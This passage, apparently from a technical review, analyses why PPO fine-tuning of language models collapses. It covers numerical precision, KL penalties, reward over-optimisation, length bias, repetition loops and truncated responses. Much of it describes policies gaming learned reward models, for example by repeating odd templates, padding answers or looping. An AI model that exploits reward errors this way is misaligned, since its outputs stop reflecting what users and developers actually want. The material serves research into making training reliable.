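Haque and colleagues attribute the error to subtracting two similar log-probabilities after rounding has removed most of their digits, but this is probably only part of the cause. BF16 numbers near −8 are 0.06 apart, so rounding both log-probabilities would distort a token's ratio by about 6%, whereas a ratio of one million requires a gap of 13.8 between them. Larger errors must have arisen elsewhere in the calculation, or the policy must already have changed sharply. The researchers avoided the problem by using 32-bit numbers throughout PPO.

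They also found that PPO could run without changing the policy. Many developers train with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Some versions of the software marked these matrices as fixed when PPO loaded them. The failure was easy to miss because the policy still wrote responses and the program still calculated losses as usual. Merging the matrices into the model and attaching a new set solved the problem.

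Haque and colleagues also added several safeguards. They normalised and clipped rewards, skipped small batches with an average ratio above 5, and restored the last good weights if any became infinite or undefined. All 15 runs then completed their 250 steps. PPO significantly raised the reward in three cases and lowered it in one. It is unclear which safeguards mattered, because the researchers compared the full set only with two broken versions, on the smallest model.

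Rounding can also affect larger models. Developers often use one program to generate responses quickly and another to calculate the updates. The programs perform operations in different orders and round differently, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format that keeps more digits but covers a narrower range. Over whole responses, FP16 made the mismatch about 24 times smaller.

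They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% accuracy in one software package and 84% in another before collapsing. With FP16, accuracy reached almost 100%. The mismatch between the two programs grew before runs collapsed, so it could serve as an early warning.

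Later results on numerical precision are mixed. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model diverged in both of its BF16 runs, and that switching to FP16 fixed this apart from rare failures. In *Relax* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model improved sooner with FP16, but its final reward was similar with both formats. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that higher precision did not prevent collapse and recommends adjusting the learning rate during training instead. Precision seems to matter a great deal in some set-ups, but it is not the only cause of collapse.

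Gao and Gao identified a different rounding problem. Training software keeps a precise 32-bit copy of the weights and rounds it to BF16 to generate responses. Near 0.02, BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a rounded weight changes only after about 60 updates of one millionth in the same direction. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, fewer than 1% of the rounded weights changed at each step, and the policy generating the responses lagged 50 to 150 steps behind. The probability ratio stayed near 1 throughout because both of its terms came from rounded weights.

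On logic puzzles, this model's accuracy peaked at 57% and then fell to 33%. As accuracy fell, the responses grew longer until 47% to 89% of them hit the length limit. Gao and Gao's remedy is to use rounding that is correct on average and to calculate updates from the same rounded copy of the model that generated the responses. With both changes, final accuracy averaged 57%, although one of the four runs still collapsed near the end.

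With only the new rounding method, a smaller model began repeating the command that marks a final answer, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 61% to 13% within 19 steps. On harder problems, it produced reasoning that never finished. Numerical errors alone can therefore cause repetition and unfinished responses, at least in this kind of training. The precision experiments on larger models mostly used GRPO or similar methods on problems with checkable answers, so they are only indirect evidence about PPO with a learned reward.

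### Which changes delayed collapse and which prevented it

Zheng and colleagues still have the most detailed tests of PPO with a learned reward. They mainly used the same 7-billion-parameter model and 28,000 prompts with which they had documented collapse under basic PPO. For each update, they sampled 128 responses and trained on them in groups of 32.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by their running standard deviation | Much the same as basic PPO |
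| Normalising and clipping rewards | Stable for a time |
| Normalising and clipping advantages | Stable for a time, but sensitive to the limit |
| Entropy bonus | Lasting stability, but only with a precise setting |
| KL penalty of 0.05 | Lasting stability |
| Pretraining the value model | Steadier start |
| Starting PPO without supervised fine-tuning | Severe loss of language ability |

The tightest reward clipping capped scores at 0.3 standard deviations above or below the average. If scores follow a bell curve, this affects about three-quarters of them, so the policy learns little more than whether a response was better or worse than average. Training looked stable, but perplexity, KL divergence and the other measures kept drifting as they had before the earlier collapse. Zheng and colleagues inferred from this trend that the policy would probably collapse if training continued, but they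 did not run the training long enough to test this. Looser limits led to higher rewards late in training, but people did not judge the responses to be better.

Clipping advantages had a similar effect. Combining several of these adjustments could make things worse, because changes to the advantages and to the value model's loss sometimes interfered with each other. The researchers recommended constraining rewards but not advantages. Changing the clipping range in PPO's objective made little difference.

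An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens. This discourages fixed patterns, but choosing words at random also increases the bonus, so developers have to cap it. Zheng and colleagues found that training was stable with one cap but collapsed when they changed that cap by 10%. They preferred the KL penalty because it kept training just as stable over time and was less sensitive to tuning.

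The value-model and fine-tuning tests started from PPO-max, the recipe that Zheng and colleagues assembled from their results. PPO-max normalises and clips rewards using running statistics and applies a KL penalty. It copies the value model from the reward model, then pretrains it before PPO begins. It keeps only a small store of past responses and limits the gradients and the value model's loss. It also adds a loss on pretraining text to preserve earlier abilities.

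Training with this recipe remained stable for 10,000 steps. People preferred the resulting English model to its SFT model by 44% to 30% on helpfulness prompts and by 62% to 5% on harmful ones, with the remaining comparisons tied. The long run tested the recipe as a whole, so it is unclear which parts were necessary, and in particular whether the pretraining loss made training more stable. Zheng and colleagues list this loss as part of PPO-max, but they treat PPO-max and PPO with the pretraining mix as separate models when they measure language understanding.

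### How much the KL penalty matters

Zheng and colleagues called the KL penalty critical to stable training and set its coefficient to 0.05. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 and thought the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary".

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Bai and colleagues' conclusion concerns only a very small KL penalty. They used a coefficient of 0.001, and the KL divergence in their runs was usually below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points. On their scale, people would choose a response that scores 0.1 points higher about 52% of the time. They concluded that such a small penalty probably had little effect, but they reported no comparison with a larger one. With a coefficient of 0.05, the same divergence would lower the reward by up to 5 points.

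The coefficients are also hard to compare because the rewards are on different scales. Bai and colleagues used the raw scores, whereas PPO-max normalises them first. If raw scores have a standard deviation of 5, normalising makes a given KL penalty five times as strong relative to the reward. The effective difference between the two penalties could therefore be much larger or smaller than fiftyfold.

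Model size may explain why Bai and colleagues needed a weaker penalty. Their models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the smaller ones were generally harder to stabilise. But this may be because the reward models were trained almost entirely on responses from 52-billion-parameter models, and so were worse at judging the smaller models' writing. Bai and colleagues did not test whether a stronger penalty would have helped.

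A low learning rate is a less convincing explanation. Bai and colleagues used one-hundredth of their pretraining rate. Large models are often pretrained at a rate of around 0.0001, which would put Bai and colleagues' PPO rate near one millionth, about twice what Zheng and colleagues used. For their final models, Bai and colleagues also halved the rate every 100,000 samples, which may have helped later in training.

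Shorter responses probably made a difference. Bai and colleagues limited them to 128 tokens in most runs and 32 in others, which prevented the steady growth in length that accompanied collapse in the chat model. They also had about 506,000 prompts, 18 times as many as Zheng and colleagues, so the policy had less opportunity to adapt to a narrow set of questions. Nobody has tested either factor separately.

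Bai and colleagues did not avoid collapse altogether either. Many of their earlier policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure, which closely resembles pattern collapse. They partly corrected this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and did not report whether a stronger KL penalty would also have worked. A KL coefficient of 0.05 does not guarantee stability, since Huang and colleagues used it for the one-billion-parameter summarisers that stopped putting spaces between words.

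Yuan and colleagues used no KL penalty. They reasoned that a policy cannot exploit a rule that checks the final answer the way it can exploit a learned reward model. The policy's responses stopped collapsing in length once they pretrained the value model. How strong a penalty a run needs may therefore depend less on PPO itself than on how easily the policy can find bad responses that score well.

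## Why chasing a learned reward produces repetition

PPO trains the policy to score highly on a reward model, which only estimates what people would prefer. If some bad responses score well, better optimisation makes them more common. A run can therefore end in bad text even with accurate advantages, a suitable learning rate and no rounding errors.

### How a small scoring error can take over a policy

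A reward model learns from labellers' comparisons of responses. PPO then changes the policy, which may produce responses unlike any the labellers compared. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers on 70% of comparisons between summaries from the SFT model, but on only 62% of those between summaries from a PPO-trained policy of the same size. Part of the drop may have occurred because the PPO pairs were harder to rank, since labellers also agreed with each other less often on them (about 60% of the time, against 71% for the SFT pairs).

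Suppose the reward model scores answers 0.1 points too high when they close with an offer of further help. The KL penalty does not necessarily keep the effect of this error small. Once the penalty is part of the reward, the best possible policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the SFT model by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then rescales the results to sum to 1. At $\beta = 0.02$, an extra 0.1 points multiplies a response's odds by $e^5$, or about 148. Suppose 1% of the SFT model's answers closed with the offer, and all answers scored the same except for an error that gave those answers an extra 0.1 points. Then 60% of the best policy's answers would close with the offer. An error of 0.2 points would raise the share to 99.6%. With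 $\beta = 0.05$, the 0.1-point error would raise it only to 7%. Real PPO runs may stop well short of this optimum, but training pushes the policy towards it.

As the policy narrows, it also samples fewer alternatives to the favoured style, and PPO learns only from the responses that the policy samples. In a batch of 512, a style with a probability of 10% appears about 51 times, while one with a probability of 0.01% appears about once in 20 batches. By then the value model predicts the high score that the favoured style earns, so a plainer answer gets a negative advantage and becomes even rarer. The reward model stays fixed, so no new human judgements correct its error.

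### Summaries optimised too far

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested this by training policies against an early version of its reward model, using a range of KL coefficients, and asking labellers to compare the resulting summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, even though the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually its predictions became negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

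The most heavily optimised policy reached a KL divergence of 250 from the SFT model. Its summaries still convey the gist of each post, but they repeat the same odd phrases. The phrase "stubbornly postponees" appears in a summary about a man who wants to take up gymnastics and in another about a landlord who has not repaired a fridge. In every printed sample, the words "negatively effecting" follow three question marks, and nearly all the samples end with a plea for help.

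This repetition occurs across prompts, so only a count over pooled responses would reveal it. The policy also had to move very far from the SFT model to produce it. A KL divergence of 250 spread over about 50 tokens means that the policy typically gave each token about 150 times the probability that the SFT model did. At $\beta = 0.02$, the penalty would be 5 points per summary, so even a fairly weak penalty should discourage such text.

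Fixed formulas can fail in the same way as learned rewards. The same researchers selected summaries by ROUGE score, which measures the overlap in wording with a human-written summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model.

### The over-optimisation curve

Tracing this rise and fall in detail would take many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then ran PPO against each proxy, mostly without a KL penalty, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

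The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For PPO, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

where KL is the policy's divergence from the SFT model, and $R$ is the gain over that model. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the set-up. (Gao and colleagues call them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but $\beta$ already stands for the KL coefficient here.) The slope is zero at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, where the gold score peaks. The whole gain has disappeared at $d = e^{a/b}$, which corresponds to 7.4 times as much KL. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is 20 and returns to its starting level at 148. The formula fails very near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

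The simplest kind of random scoring error would not produce this fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise followed bell curves with equal variance, each extra point on the proxy would still bring half a point of gold on average. Since the gold score fell, the errors must have had some other structure. For example, the proxy may have systematically overrated unfamiliar text.

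Better reward models delayed the damage. Gao and colleagues could keep $a$ constant across reward models of different sizes, while $b$ fell as the reward model grew. More training comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence.

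They also tested the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the coefficient. The penalty therefore had much the same effect as stopping the run early. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score without raising the gold score. The researchers warn that this finding may be sensitive to other training settings, so the penalty might still improve the direction in which a policy moves in a different set-up.

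Later papers build on this curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted well when GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold score, with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the rise and fall as established and examines how far a policy should move, given the number of comparisons used to train its reward model.

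The judges in these experiments were models, so the location of the peak is weak evidence of when people would start to notice a decline. A falling score is also not enough to tell whether the text is repetitive, because over-optimised text can be fluent.

### Reward earned by length

Reward models often give too much weight to length, which bears directly on repetition. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions, with preference measured by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which prompting tricks produced the better and worse replies automatically.

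"A Long Way to Go" (Singhal et al., 2023) groups responses into 20-token length ranges and compares SFT and PPO responses within each range, so any remaining gain in reward cannot come from the policy writing longer answers. The paper also tests PPO with a reward that depends only on how close a response is to a target length.

| Preferences | Average tokens, SFT | Average tokens, PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | PPO preferred to SFT | Length-only PPO preferred to SFT |
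|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure is based on few comparable responses, because the WebGPT policy rarely wrote answers as short as the SFT model's. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, but the share rose only to 15%. The last two columns come from simulated judges built on OpenAI models, and these judges may favour long answers. Longer answers can also be better. Even so, a length target did about as well as a learned reward on all three datasets.

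The preference data favored longer responses only mildly. Always choosing the longer response matched the recorded preference 56% of the time for WebGPT, 60% for Stack and 63% for RLCD. But for responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had little confidence on most training examples, and that their confident predictions tended to follow length. The models seem to have learned length, which is an easy feature, and missed harder ones.

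Balancing the data by length had mixed results. On Stack, the policy trained with a balanced reward model produced outputs averaging only 148 tokens, and the judges preferred them to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but left the reward model barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation remained at 0.62. The earlier summarisation work found a similar bias. When a labeller improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

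Correcting for length does not prevent over-optimisation in general. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction changed the relationship between KL and quality but did not stop quality from declining, and may have made the decline worse. Smaller models, and models with a tighter KL limit, relied more on length.

A policy that earns reward for length can add useful detail, pad its answer with generalities or repeat itself. Which of these training favours depends partly on how the reward model scores repetition. The reward model used by Huang and colleagues gave an obvious loop a lower score. But a paraphrase of an earlier point is harder to recognise, and a reward model that relies on length may well score it highly.

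### When the reward model is retrained

Developers can retrain the reward model on the policy's latest responses so that it learns to score what the policy now writes. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this can fail. The policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, and those responses then dominate the new training data. Retraining may correct that error, but by then the policy has moved to other responses that the reward model scores unreliably. In the worst case, retraining reinforces the errors that the policy exploited.

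PPO leaves out this effect because it treats the current reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues derive the missing term, which measures how training on a response would change future scores. Their practical correction lowers the score of a response that the reward model overrates, and lowers it more if that score is easy to shift.

The first test of the idea was a simulation without language, where the policy chose ten numbers and true quality peaked at a single point. Over 4,000 rounds, ordinary retraining approached the peak and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. Simpler changes also worked. Widening the reward model's two layers from 32 to 256 units largely removed the drift, and keeping all past training data brought the policy close to the peak. Keeping only the last 500 examples did not reliably help.

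The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and did not use PPO. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight responses of up to 32 tokens, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. Another language model then judged the finished models' answers to 817 questions that test truthfulness. The corrected version won 440 comparisons against ordinary retraining and lost 256, but it used the true preferences to calculate its correction. A version that used estimated preferences won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. Both comparisons are between retrained models, so they do not show that ordinary retraining made the model worse than it was before.

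They also show little about repetition. A frozen copy of Llama stood in for human preference, favouring the response to whose tokens it assigned higher probability on average. Language models assign high probability to text that repeats in a loop, so this judge might even have preferred it. The work plausibly explains how a policy could keep exploiting a reward model despite retraining, but gives no direct evidence that this would produce repeated text.

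### Why the KL penalty may barely discourage a loop

The strange Reddit summaries incurred a large KL penalty because the SFT model assigned a low probability to almost every token. But once a phrase has looped several times, the SFT model, like the policy, assigns a high probability to another repeat, so the penalty for each further repeat becomes small.

The following figures are invented, and they treat each repeat as a single step. KL is in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give.

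| | Policy | SFT model | Cost of each repeat | Number of repeats | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First repeat | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 nats | 1 | 2.89 nats |
| Later repeats | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.095 nats | 49 | 4.67 nats |

The loop adds about 7.6 nats to the KL term, which at $\beta = 0.02$ lowers the total reward by 0.15 points. If the extra length raises the reward model's score by more than that, looping increases the total reward. By comparison, 50 non-repeated tokens, each twice as likely under the policy as under the SFT model, would add 35 nats and lower the total reward by 0.69 points.

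The result depends heavily on the probability the SFT model assigns to the phrase as it repeats. If that probability stays at 0.90, a loop of 500 repeats incurs a penalty of about 50 nats, or 1 point. If it rises to 0.98 from the second repeat onwards, the penalty is only 8 nats, or 0.16 points.

Measurements of pretrained models broadly support this pattern. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested a 750-million-parameter model on 3,000 sentences, each repeated up to 100 times. After a sentence had appeared once, more than 90% of its tokens were more probable, and their probabilities kept rising with each repeat before levelling off. Probabilities rose faster and further for ordinary sentences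 than for strings of random words, so a loop of ordinary language should add less to the KL penalty than a loop of gibberish. These were pretrained models, though, and fine-tuning on good demonstrations might lower the probability an SFT model assigns to repetition.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) measured a closely related effect during PPO training. The policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the Mixtral base model wrote the student's. The reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive. A constant KL penalty was hard to tune because it either had no effect once the policy had found a high-scoring strategy or prevented any learning. The researchers instead limited the policy to a fixed total KL over each 256-token conversation.

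With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to give empty replies. The student then tended to reply with nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned 0.5 out of 1. The policy used much of its KL budget in the first few turns to establish this silence. After that, the base model also predicted silence, so continuing it added very little KL. With 10 nats, the policy learned the same behavior less successfully. GPT-3.5 judged the base model's conversations better than the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time, and more complex or unpredictable 96% of the time.

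Empty turns were at least as frequent when the conversation was longer but the limit on total KL stayed the same, even though the average KL per token fell. So a low average KL per token does not guarantee that a policy behaves like its reference model. Cohen and colleagues recommend looking at the total KL.

They also proved a related result for an ideal predictor that weighs every computable explanation of the data so far. Such a predictor must give some probability to simple rules like "from now on, say nothing", because past data cannot exclude them in a new situation. Once the policy starts following the rule, the predictor assigns a higher probability to more of the same, so the total KL has an upper limit that does not depend on how long the behaviour lasts. Real language models only approximate such a predictor, and the experiment involved six trained policies that repeated silence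 instead of words. Even so, the KL followed the same pattern as in the invented loop, large at first and small afterwards.

Singhal and colleagues suggested the opposite, that repetitive text probably has a higher KL divergence, so the penalty prevents it. This was their explanation for why length-only training worked better with the penalty than without it. On RLCD, for instance, the judges preferred the policy to the SFT model 64% of the time with the penalty and 51% without. But the policy without the penalty also wrote much longer responses, averaging 163 tokens against 98, so repetition may not explain the difference.

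Both views may be partly right. The penalty is highest when a loop begins, so it could prevent many loops from starting and still do little to end one. Adding up the log-ratios at each position, separately for looping and normal responses, would show whether real SFT models behave this way.

### Whether PPO creates loops or amplifies them

The same tendency that keeps the KL penalty on loops small can also produce them without any reward. Under greedy decoding, a model writes a probable sentence, the sentence becomes more probable because it has just appeared, and the model writes it again. Xu and colleagues explain the loops in their pretrained model this way. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found that the effect was pronounced under greedy decoding and that random sampling reduced it.

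More recent systems show similar behaviour. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) examines models that listen and speak at the same time. The word that dominated a loop was usually one the model had already been saying increasingly often. When the researchers inserted the word "purple" into the conversation, the models said it more often over the next 20 seconds, and more insertions strengthened the effect. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents a loop from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the coding tool Cursor and describes such failures as uncommon. A single incident cannot show which stage of training was responsible.

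PPO could amplify this tendency just by making the policy more certain, because sampling from a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one token is almost the same as greedy decoding. For example, suppose each extra nat of log-probability under the SFT model adds 0.02 points to the score, and $\beta$ is also 0.02. By the formula for the best policy, that policy squares the SFT model's probability for each whole response and rescales. This shifts probability from improbable responses to probable ones, much as lowering the sampling temperature does.

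However, reward models do not necessarily give higher scores to more probable text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the larger reward model gave the higher score to the more probable of two summaries from the SFT model of the same size only 54.5% of the time. Amplification by this route would be weak in that case, although a policy can become more certain for other reasons.

R1-Zero repeated itself without a learned reward, and other researchers training reasoning models have also had to deal with repetition. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) reports that training for long reasoning often leaves out the KL penalty. It also found that training could collapse when the model began producing a narrow set of similar outputs. The project added a repetition penalty that was larger the earlier the repetition began, and training became more stable for a 7-billion-parameter model. *Stop Rewarding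 Hallucinated Steps* (2026) also deducts reward when the share of repeated n-grams passes a threshold. These penalties would help whether reinforcement learning created the repetition or only amplified it, so their success does not identify the cause.

On this evidence, the learned reward explains well why templates recur across prompts, as in the pleading Reddit summaries. It explains loops within a single response less convincingly, because these also occur without a learned reward, and the evidence that a learned reward makes them more common is mostly indirect.

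A matched comparison of the SFT model with several PPO checkpoints would help separate the explanations. If PPO only amplifies an existing weakness, loops should become more frequent mainly on prompts where the SFT model already loops occasionally, and raising the temperature should remove many of them. If loops appear on prompts where thousands of SFT samples contain none, the reward is a more likely cause.

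The reward model can also score each looping response twice, once as written and once with the repeats deleted. If the shorter version scores higher, the reward model is not rewarding the loop, and something else is probably causing it. If the longer version scores higher by more than its additional KL penalty, PPO has a direct incentive to produce it. Retraining the same SFT model with a length-balanced reward model would then test whether removing the incentive removes the loops. Both policies would need to reach a similar KL divergence from the SFT model, since otherwise the retrained one might loop less only because it had changed less.

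## Why responses are cut off mid-sentence

Both repetitive loops and ordinary long answers can reach the length limit before the policy produces an end-of-text token. PPO may then make these unfinished responses rarer or more common, depending on the score they receive.

Training needs a limit on response length because generating responses is slow. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that generation took more than 95% of PPO training time, and a single response that never ended would hold up its whole batch. Limits have grown as tasks have required longer responses. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 24 tokens for a story continuation and 75 for a summary. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used a limit of 1,024 tokens for general answers, and limits for reasoning models are often between 8,000 and 32,000.

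A sentence can also break off because the policy produced the end-of-text token too soon. The result looks the same as a response cut off at the length limit, but the policy has to learn to keep going rather than to stop before the limit.

### Scoring a response that never ended

The reward model's output is a valid score only at the end-of-text token, which a truncated response lacks. The code that Huang and colleagues describe still returns a number. It reads the output just before the padding that fills out short responses, or at the last token if there is no padding. In a truncated response, the last token is whichever one fell at the length limit.

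Huang and colleagues print the reward model's outputs for one summary that ends "leave me alone?". The outputs are −4.63 at "leave", −3.93 at "me", −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-text token. If the limit had cut the summary off after "me", it would have scored −3.93. Their reward models' outputs before the end were mostly negative, so a truncated response would usually have scored badly. But training does not guarantee this, and another reward model, or the same one applied to unusual text from the policy, could give high outputs in the middle of a sentence.

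Suppose a finished answer scores 1.5 and a response cut off at the length limit scores 2.0. If the value model predicts something in between, the truncated response gets positive advantages and the finished one gets negative advantages. PPO then makes every token of the truncated response more likely, which lowers the probability of the alternatives at those positions, including the end-of-text token. It also directly lowers the probability of the end-of-text token that closed the finished answer. After enough rounds, the policy may rarely finish a response. The average reward would rise throughout, so the problem would not show up in the reward curve.

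### The pressure to stop early

The KL penalty, by contrast, favors shorter responses. Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, point out that the expected penalty is a sum over tokens in which no term is negative. Each extra token can therefore only add to it. If the policy averages 0.1 nats per token and $\beta$ is 0.05, a 100-token answer loses 0.5 points and a 500-token answer loses 2.5. If the reward model scores both answers equally, the shorter one ends up with a higher total reward.

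This mostly favours short, complete answers, but it can also favour an abrupt ending. Suppose a policy is halfway through an answer, with 200 tokens to go. At the same rate, finishing would add another point of penalty. Stopping immediately also adds a penalty, because the SFT model gives an end-of-text token a very low probability in the middle of a sentence. If the policy gives it a probability of 0.5 there and the SFT model gives it 0.001, the log-ratio is 6.2 and the penalty is 0.31. Stopping therefore avoids about 0.69 points of penalty, and it raises the total reward if the reward model scores the fragment less than 0.69 points below the finished answer. With a reward model trained on human comparisons, the gap will probably be larger than that. The policy can also reduce its penalty without writing less, by staying closer to the SFT model's wording.

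Ye and colleagues wanted longer reasoning, so they offset the penalty with a reward for length, weighting correctness at 0.8 and length at 0.2. With the correctness reward alone, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not begin writing longer solutions to mathematics problems, but a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did. The pressure towards short answers therefore does not always prevent longer ones.

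In many cases, the models exploited the length reward by repeating themselves, so Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o score the effort and creativity of the reasoning instead. Their observation is more direct evidence than most that rewarding length can produce repetition, although they do not say how often it happened.

### The "EOS trick"

Huang and colleagues noticed that summaries from OpenAI's original summarisation model always had fewer than 48 tokens and ended with the end-of-text token. They worked out a likely explanation from the published code and earlier work, and called it the EOS (end-of-sequence) trick.

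The policy always generates exactly 48 tokens, even if it produces an end-of-text token earlier. In Huang and colleagues' reproduction, which splits words differently, the same length is 53 tokens. The program then finds the first end-of-text token and replaces everything after it with padding, and the reward model scores what remains. If the response contains no end-of-text token, the program replaces the score with −1. Huang and colleagues only suspect that OpenAI's summarisation model used this −1 replacement.

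The −1 goes back to Ziegler and colleagues, who used it for a slightly different fault. They gave −1 to any story continuation without a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens, and to any summary without a line break between the 55th and 75th. They had scaled the reward model so that the original model's responses had a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1, so the penalty was one standard deviation below the mean. If the scores were normally distributed, about 16% of the original model's responses would have scored even lower.

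*Unpacking DPO and PPO* describes a much harsher version of the trick, which gives truncated responses a large negative reward such as −10. The paper does not normalise its rewards, and it notes that output ranges can vary widely between reward models. None of the five earlier open-source PPO projects in its comparison used the trick. Neither this paper nor Huang and colleagues report a run without the trick, so the argument for it rests mainly on the undefined score.

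The trick works only if the policy sometimes ends a response before the length limit. If every response reaches the limit, they all receive −1, so the scores don't favour stopping. This can happen if the SFT model never learned to end its responses, for instance because its training data also used the end-of-text token as padding.

### How large the penalty must be

Return to the truncated response that scored 2.0 by accident, and add a harder prompt on which the policy's finished answers score −1.5.

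| | No penalty | Penalty of −1 | Penalty of −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated response | 2.0 | −1 | −10 |
| Finished answer, easier prompt | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Finished answer, harder prompt | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Gain from finishing, easier prompt | −0.5 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| Gain from finishing, harder prompt | −3.5 | −0.5 | 8.5 |

A penalty of −1 solves the problem on the easier prompt, but on the harder one the policy still gains half a point by running to the length limit. Since the policy and the value model both take the prompt as input, training can produce a policy that finishes easy answers but runs to the limit on hard ones. The overall share of unfinished responses might look acceptable even if most of them come from a few kinds of prompt.

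Finished text does score this low. Huang and colleagues show several summaries of a post by someone with romantic feelings for a friend. The SFT model's summary scored −3.4 and the human-written one −1.7, and both were complete. A policy that could do no better than the SFT model on that post would gain 2.4 points by never finishing its summary.

A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so a fixed penalty has no consistent effect unless developers also fix the scale of the scores. Huang and colleagues trained 2.8-billion-parameter reward models with four random seeds, and the models' average scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A penalty score of −1 could therefore be lower than the scores of nearly all finished summaries with one seed but above average with another.

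They remedied this by shifting each reward model so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. This makes a penalty of −1 comparable across reward models, but centring controls only the average. Scores within a single reward model typically had a standard deviation of 1.4 to 1.9, so −1 is well inside the normal range. It would be safer to score a large sample of finished SFT responses before PPO begins, then set the penalty below almost all of those scores.

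Giving truncated responses an extremely low score also causes a problem when developers normalise advantages. In a batch of 64 where finished answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, three truncated responses scoring −10 raise the standard deviation of the whole batch to about 2.5. If, for simplicity, each response's advantage is its score minus the batch average, normalisation shrinks a one-point difference between two finished answers to 0.4. Most of the update then teaches the model to finish its responses, and less of it teaches the model to write better answers. The effect fades once truncation becomes rare.

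### When good reasoning runs out of room

Newer work on overlong responses mostly concerns models that reason at length about problems with checkable answers. In that setting, a program marks an unfinished response wrong because it contains no final answer. The score is therefore well defined, but the reasoning may have been sound and only too long. These results are only a partial guide to PPO with a learned reward.

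*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a modified version of GRPO with two treatments for this. The researchers first tried overlong filtering, which leaves truncated responses out of the loss so that they neither raise nor lower any token's probability. They then added a penalty that grows with length:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{buffer}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{buffer}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{buffer}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{buffer}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1 & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

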